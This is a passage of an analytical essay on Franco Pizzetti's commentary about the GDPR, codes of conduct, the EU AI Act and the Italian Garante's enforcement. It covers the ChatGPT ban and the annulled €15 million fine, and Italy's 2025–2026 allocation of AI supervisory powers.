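Under Article 40 of the GDPR, an association of companies drafts a code on how to apply the GDPR in its sector, and the national authority approves it. If a code covers several countries, the EDPB gives an opinion and the Commission can make the code valid throughout the EU. A monitoring body then checks that companies comply, handles complaints and can suspend a company from the code. Pizzetti describes an approved code as a sort of annex to the GDPR for that sector. It could settle, for example, which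 company informs people when their data is passed from one company to another and which one must act on an objection.

The GDPR also provides for certification, seals and marks, which a company can request for its own use of data. Pizzetti values them mainly as a way to win people's trust. They are less useful for the chain because they certify what one company does and don't divide duties among several.

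Credit reporting shows that the remedy can work. Decree 101 of 2018 repealed the old Italian code of practice for consumer-credit databases but, as Pizzetti notes, left it in force for six more months so that the industry could propose a new one under Article 40. The Garante approved the new code, which covers automated credit scoring, in September 2019. But this was a favourable case, because the industry was well organised and already had a code to revise.

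He is more critical of the Italian legislation. In the last of his chapters on the amended Privacy Code, he calls it "una occasione colta a metà" (a chance half taken). He thinks the assumptions of the old Code still influence the new text. The drafters also left out rules on how the Garante works with other EU authorities in cross-border cases, and he raises the possibility of a further decree to complete the legislation.

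He then asks whether the GDPR is another partly missed opportunity, or a demanding framework that the authorities must take up the challenge of making work. His introduction to the same book suggests the second answer. He wants the authorities to apply the existing rules flexibly for now, and leaves amendments to future legislators, "quando i tempi saranno maturi" (when the time is ripe).

### The case against relying on soft law

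Pizzetti raises several of the objections himself. Companies write the codes through their own associations. A recital in the GDPR's non-binding preamble says that they should consult the people affected, but Article 40 does not require this or specify what happens if a company breaks a code. Italian law is stricter about the "regole deontologiche", the rules of conduct that the Garante promotes in areas left to national law. The Garante must hold a public consultation on these for at least 60 days, and using data in breach of them is unlawful. In her introduction to the Pisa collection, Dianora Poletti doubts that "soft law" still accurately describes the authorities' measures.

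He also identifies a conflict of powers over health, genetic and biometric data, where the Garante's safeguards act as extra conditions on use. Pizzetti asks whether an industry can still propose a code under Article 40 in these fields and, if so, whether the Italian conditions would bind it. He wanted the EDPB to deal with this quickly, because AI in these fields could develop much faster than the authorities could regulate it. In the later commentary, the constitutional lawyer Raffaele Bifulco examined the constitutional and other limits on adapting the general law through codes.

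Pizzetti leaves a more serious objection unanswered in the Pisa essay. An association normally represents one industry, but the chain involves several. A code for banks and credit bureaus does not bind the software company that developed the scoring model, or the data broker that supplied the examples. Joining a code is also voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to do so. A code could cover the whole chain only if all these industries agreed on it, and they would have to negotiate who bears the liability.

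Soft-law powers can also be repealed. Pizzetti's list of provisions that had greatly strengthened the Garante included its power to set general measures for high-risk uses of data in the public interest. The Italian government repealed this power by decree in October 2021, and Parliament confirmed the repeal.

For these reasons, codes seem more useful for spelling out the details of a duty than for deciding who has it. The SCHUFA judgment binds every credit bureau in the EU, including those that never joined a code. A code could set a standard format for the explanation a bureau must give.

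### Proposals to amend the GDPR

Codes and certification already have to take account of the needs of small and medium-sized businesses. In May 2025 the Commission proposed extending this requirement to companies with fewer than 750 employees.

A broader proposal followed in November 2025, separate from the amendment that has since postponed parts of the AI Act. It would change several of the rules that AI strains:

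- A company could take an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the same decision.
- The GDPR would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object.
- One EU-wide list would replace the national lists of uses that require an impact assessment.
- Information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could.

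Under the first change, the bank in the hypothetical case would no longer have to answer the argument that its staff could have assessed the application. The applicant would still have the right to have an employee reconsider the refusal.

The new definition of personal data would affect the chain most. In September 2025 the Court of Justice had already accepted that coded data is not always personal data for whoever receives it. Under the proposal, a developer with no reasonable means of identifying a bank's customers could train a scoring model on the bank's coded records without being subject to the GDPR for that data, so that stage of the chain would have no controller.

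## His policy writing on the AI Act and the role of the authorities

In his commentary on the GDPR, Pizzetti asks how far an existing regulation can govern AI. He turns to the overall purpose of the EU's digital laws in his contributions to the 2024 and 2025 volumes.

### A digital market or a digital space

In *Il Regolamento europeo sulla IA come parte integrante della normativa UE*, the opening chapter of the 2025 volume, Pizzetti treats the AI Act primarily as a step towards the single digital space, his term for the EU as one area of common digital rules. He accepts that the EU also wanted to set rules for the rest of the world, but considers this aim secondary.

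Pizzetti agrees with the common view that the EU regulates digital services to keep its single market from fragmenting. If each country had its own rules on AI, a company could not sell the same system throughout the Union. But if this were the only reason for the laws, he thinks, the EU's aim of regulating a market in data would absorb its separate aim of defending citizens' fundamental rights. Data would increasingly be treated as goods to buy and sell, and protecting people would come to mean regulating that trade well. He considers this shift almost inevitable and says it is already visible.

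A 2019 directive on digital content illustrates the problem. It gives consumers contractual remedies when they supply personal data instead of paying for a service, although its preamble says that personal data cannot be considered a commodity.

Pizzetti addresses this problem by reading the laws as part of the Digital Decade, the EU's programme for digital technology up to 2030. Because the programme includes a view of what a digital society should be like, he argues that the laws adopted under it protect people's rights in a digital "space" and not only in a digital "market". He concludes that, on this reading, the human-centred principle, the EU's repeated statement that technology should serve people, is no longer a purely ethical standard and requires anyone who applies EU digital law to interpret that law in a way that fits people's rights and needs.

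By 2025 Pizzetti had made fundamental rights the foundation of the whole system, going further than in his earlier work. In the commentary on the amended Privacy Code, they were a limit that the new rules on the data economy could not cross. *Introduzione alla regolazione europea della società digitale*, in the 2024 volume, still described the single digital space as the single market's evolution in the digital age.

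### What the official texts support

Two of the three dates Pizzetti relies on are wrong. He dates the decision that established the Digital Decade programme to 30 November 2022, but the Parliament and the Council signed it on 14 December. He also dates the AI Act's final approval to 14 May 2024, but the Council voted on 21 May. He correctly dates the Commission's publication of its Digital Compass, the policy paper behind the programme, to 9 March 2021.

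These slips do not affect the argument. It matters more that he calls the 2022 text a decision in one place and a communication in another. A communication only states the Commission's policy. The decision is binding, but it mainly commits governments and EU institutions to work towards targets, such as having 75% of companies use cloud computing, big data or AI. Its objectives include a human-centred digital environment, but its legal basis is the treaty article on industrial competitiveness, which makes it an odd foundation for putting rights before the market.

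The AI Act has two treaty bases. Nearly all of it rests on Article 114, on the internal market, while Article 16, on data protection, supports only certain limits on police use of AI, such as facial recognition in public places. The GDPR rests on Article 16 alone. This does not refute Pizzetti, because the Court of Justice lets laws based on Article 114 pursue other aims, and the Act's first article mentions human-centred AI and fundamental rights, although it puts the functioning of the internal market first.

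The Act's full title lists nine earlier EU laws that it amends, and he also takes this list as a sign that the Act is mainly about building the single digital space. But eight of the nine deal with the safety, security or technical approval of vehicles, aircraft, ship equipment and railways, so the list is a better sign that the Act is a product-safety law.

Under the AI Act, a company that develops a high-risk system must test it against technical requirements, document the results and attach a CE mark, as a toy manufacturer does. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the company carries out this check itself. The lawyer Enrico Pelino argued in 2024 that the Act is in some respects a step back. Tosi (2025), in *Prime riflessioni sulla tutela della persona e dei dati personali*, also finds it less forceful than the GDPR. In his view, the legislature sought to balance fundamental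 rights against market interests, partly to help Europe catch up in AI, and weakened the result with too many exceptions.

The Act gives individuals some rights. They can complain to the supervising authority, and can ask for an explanation of a decision that relies on most kinds of high-risk system. If a court had to choose between a narrow and a broad reading of the right to an explanation, Pizzetti's principle would give it a reason to choose the broad one. But the principle could not supply rules that the legislature left out. For example, the Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and no principle of interpretation could extend that ban to shops.

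Pizzetti's argument also has a weakness. He shows that a market reading would harm rights, which is a reason to prefer his own reading but does not prove that the legislature shared it. He seems aware of this, since he writes only that the Union "sembra aver voluto dimostrare" (seems to have wanted to show) that it was building a legal order for the digital world.

### Foreign companies and the Brussels effect

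In the 2024 introduction, Pizzetti explains why he expects EU rules to matter outside Europe. A company that serves people in the EU must follow EU rules wherever it is based, or give up one of the most attractive markets in the world. He contrasts this approach with China's central direction of technology and with countries that leave digital services to the market. He thinks the EU needs its own computing power and secure, connected networks as well as rules, and he cites Mario Draghi's calls for enormous investment.

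Pizzetti writes as if the EU suddenly gained this power over foreign companies after almost a decade of the GDPR. But the GDPR has covered foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU since it began to apply in 2018. The AI Act goes further and covers foreign companies whose systems produce results for use in the EU.

He also says that the new laws strengthen the Commission, which can update some of the rules without asking Parliament for a new law. His example is the Commission's AI Office, which started work on 21 February 2024, before the AI Act had passed. He turned out to be right, as the final Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission does so through the Office.

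His hopes for worldwide influence are more doubtful. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because foreign firms want access to its market, and in the 2025 chapter Pizzetti says that the EU's digital programme aimed from the start to extend it. Tosi thinks the AI Act will not repeat the GDPR's success, which he sees in the laws of Brazil, Japan, India and California. He gives three reasons:

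- The Commission announced its plans in 2020, and other governments then began preparing laws of their own.
- Other countries may borrow the idea of regulating by risk, but they will not treat European standards and certificates as universal. Colorado passed its own AI law on 17 May 2024, days before the EU finished.
- The GDPR protects a fundamental right, which is easy to export. The AI Act mostly sets product requirements for the European market, and the United States and China are pursuing opposite policies.

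Pizzetti's view of market access and Tosi's view of imitation could both be right, because a foreign developer may have to follow the Act in Europe even if its own government ignores it. But the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so for now the EU cannot show other governments how the largest part of the Act works in practice.

### What he asks of the data-protection authorities

Pizzetti's 2018 article first appeared as the preface to a book for the Garante's twentieth anniversary. In it, he argues that the GDPR changed the purpose of data-protection authorities. Under the 1995 Directive, they mainly protected individuals, often after a complaint. Now they also protect society as a whole, so they should act before anyone complains.

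His most interesting evidence is the rule on data breaches. A company that loses personal data must tell the authority unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it normally has to tell the people affected only if the risk is high. If the GDPR were only about individual rights, he says, the rule would be the other way round. A simpler explanation may be that people would stop reading the warnings if they received one for every minor leak. But Pizzetti can also point to Article 57, which requires authorities to inform the public about risks and to monitor new technology.

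Pizzetti wanted the authorities to study non-personal data too, and AI that analyses anonymous data. He asked Parliament for adequate funding, a more transparent way of choosing the Garante's members, and a law setting out the limits of the Garante's powers and how it should cooperate with other regulators. In the later commentary, he urged the Garante's board for 2020–2027 to work with the competition and communications authorities as well as its European counterparts. He hoped the regular European overview he proposed would lead to shared guiding criteria, including ethical ones.

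Cooperation between regulators has advanced the most. The Garante and Italy's competition and communications authorities published a joint inquiry into big data in February 2020. The Court of Justice made cooperation a duty in a July 2023 judgment about Meta. A competition authority may examine whether a company has broken the GDPR, but it must consult the data-protection authorities and cannot contradict their decisions. Sarzana (2026) reports in *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione* that Italy's Court of Cassation cited this judgment in a ruling in the Garante's favour.

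The European overview does not seem to exist in the form Pizzetti proposed. The EDPB publishes an annual report on its work, and the authority that supervises the EU's institutions has issued forecasts about new technologies since 2021. Neither is a joint review by the national authorities of whether the rules are keeping up. Data-protection authorities from around the world adopted a declaration on ethics in AI in October 2018, before he made his proposal.

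The Garante has become more active. According to Garante Privacy (2026), it began 2025 by restricting how the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek could use Italian users' data, and later opened an inquiry into deepfakes. In July 2026 it fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 after an inquiry it started itself. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the operator had been late with its impact assessment and that its safeguards for minors were inadequate. The board under Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president since 2020, made these decisions. They match Pizzetti's advice, but they do not prove that the board was following it.

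### The ChatGPT case

The Garante's best-known intervention in AI began with a data breach at ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The Garante opened an inquiry after reading about the breach in the press, and on 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT there. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions, and the service was back by the end of the month. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* says that OpenAI promised to make its privacy policy more visible and to give people throughout the EU a form to opt out of having their data used for training. This supports Pizzetti's point about market access, since a single national authority obtained a change for users across the EU.

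The later penalty failed. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to report the breach to the Garante;
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began;
- given people inadequate information about the use of their data;
- not set up age checks;
- not carried out the public information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

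OpenAI went to court, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante was not the right authority to take it.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no office in the EU, so any national authority could act. OpenAI told the court that it had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. On 15 February 2024 the Irish data-protection authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU, which made the Irish authority the lead authority. By then the Garante had started formal proceedings. It sent Ireland the file on the continuing violations and kept the cases it considered complete.

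The court held that the Garante should have sent everything. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the EDPB, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already taken a final decision. The court found no legal basis for separating completed violations from continuing ones. It added that the distinction would force a judge to examine the violations before knowing who had the power to decide on them.

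PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who note that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. So the Italian courts have not settled whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no further step in the case.

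The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the record as "one fine, zero survivors". This was too harsh even in March 2026, because the Garante had also fined the company behind the chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025. The judgment does, however, let a company from outside the EU take a case away from a national authority by opening a genuine European headquarters before the final decision.

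Pizzetti had asked the Garante both to take the initiative and to work closely with its European counterparts. In 2023 it could take the initiative alone because no lead authority existed, but by the time of the fine it no longer could. In his commentary on the amended Code, Pizzetti had criticised the lack of Italian rules on cross-border cooperation, and in the same volume Rocco Panetta pointed out that the GDPR does not clearly define "establishment". The gap in this case was in the GDPR itself, which has no rule for a company that acquires its first EU establishment halfway through a case.

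The judgment also shows that soft law can have more influence than the previous section's objections to codes of conduct might suggest. The court acknowledged that the EDPB's opinion was not a primary source of EU law, but treated it as an authoritative guide, and the opinion determined the outcome of the case.

### Italy's choice of AI authorities

In the 2018 article, Pizzetti wrote that data-protection authorities have more expertise and experience with data than any other European institution. The Garante made a similar argument when the government was deciding who should enforce the AI Act in Italy. In March 2024 Stanzione told Parliament and the government that the Garante had the competence and independence to enforce the Act.

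In Law 132 of 23 September 2025, Parliament instead gave the main powers to AgID, the agency for digital administration, and ACN, the national cybersecurity agency. Both come under the prime minister's authority, whereas the Garante is independent of the government. The law does include the principle that Pizzetti emphasises, as it promotes AI "in una dimensione antropocentrica", or in a human-centred dimension (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

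On 3 July 2026, the government sent Parliament a draft decree with the details. AgID would approve the bodies that certify AI systems, and ACN would supervise most systems on the market. The financial regulators would supervise high-risk systems in their own sector. The Garante would supervise only the high-risk uses that Article 74(8) of the AI Act reserves for data protection authorities, mainly in policing, migration, justice and elections.

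The Garante gave its view on 14 July. Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) is favourable, with four conditions. The decree should:

- let the Garante issue guidelines in its own area, as the other authorities can in theirs;
- apply the Privacy Code's procedure to the Garante's fines, including its rules on where the money goes;
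- make clear whether the state is liable for the Garante's assessments of AI systems;
- include the Garante in the national "sandbox", a supervised space for testing AI, whenever a project uses personal data.

The draft requires that a person with real power, not a machine alone, make decisions such as hiring and dismissal. The Garante also suggested extending this requirement to evaluations that could seriously affect someone's job. The draft provides no extra money, and the Garante warned that its current funding was insufficient. Underfunding was one of the problems Pizzetti had asked Parliament to fix in 2018.

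The government had to ask for this opinion but did not have to follow it. The cabinet gave the decree final approval on 4 August, according to Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026).

The draft did meet another of Pizzetti's 2018 requests by requiring the AI agencies and financial regulators to coordinate and share information with the Garante. They will need to do so because their responsibilities can overlap. In the earlier example of the refused loan, the Bank of Italy would check the lender's scoring software under the AI Act, while the Garante would enforce the applicant's right to have an employee reconsider her case. If the two disagreed about the software, the lender could face conflicting demands.
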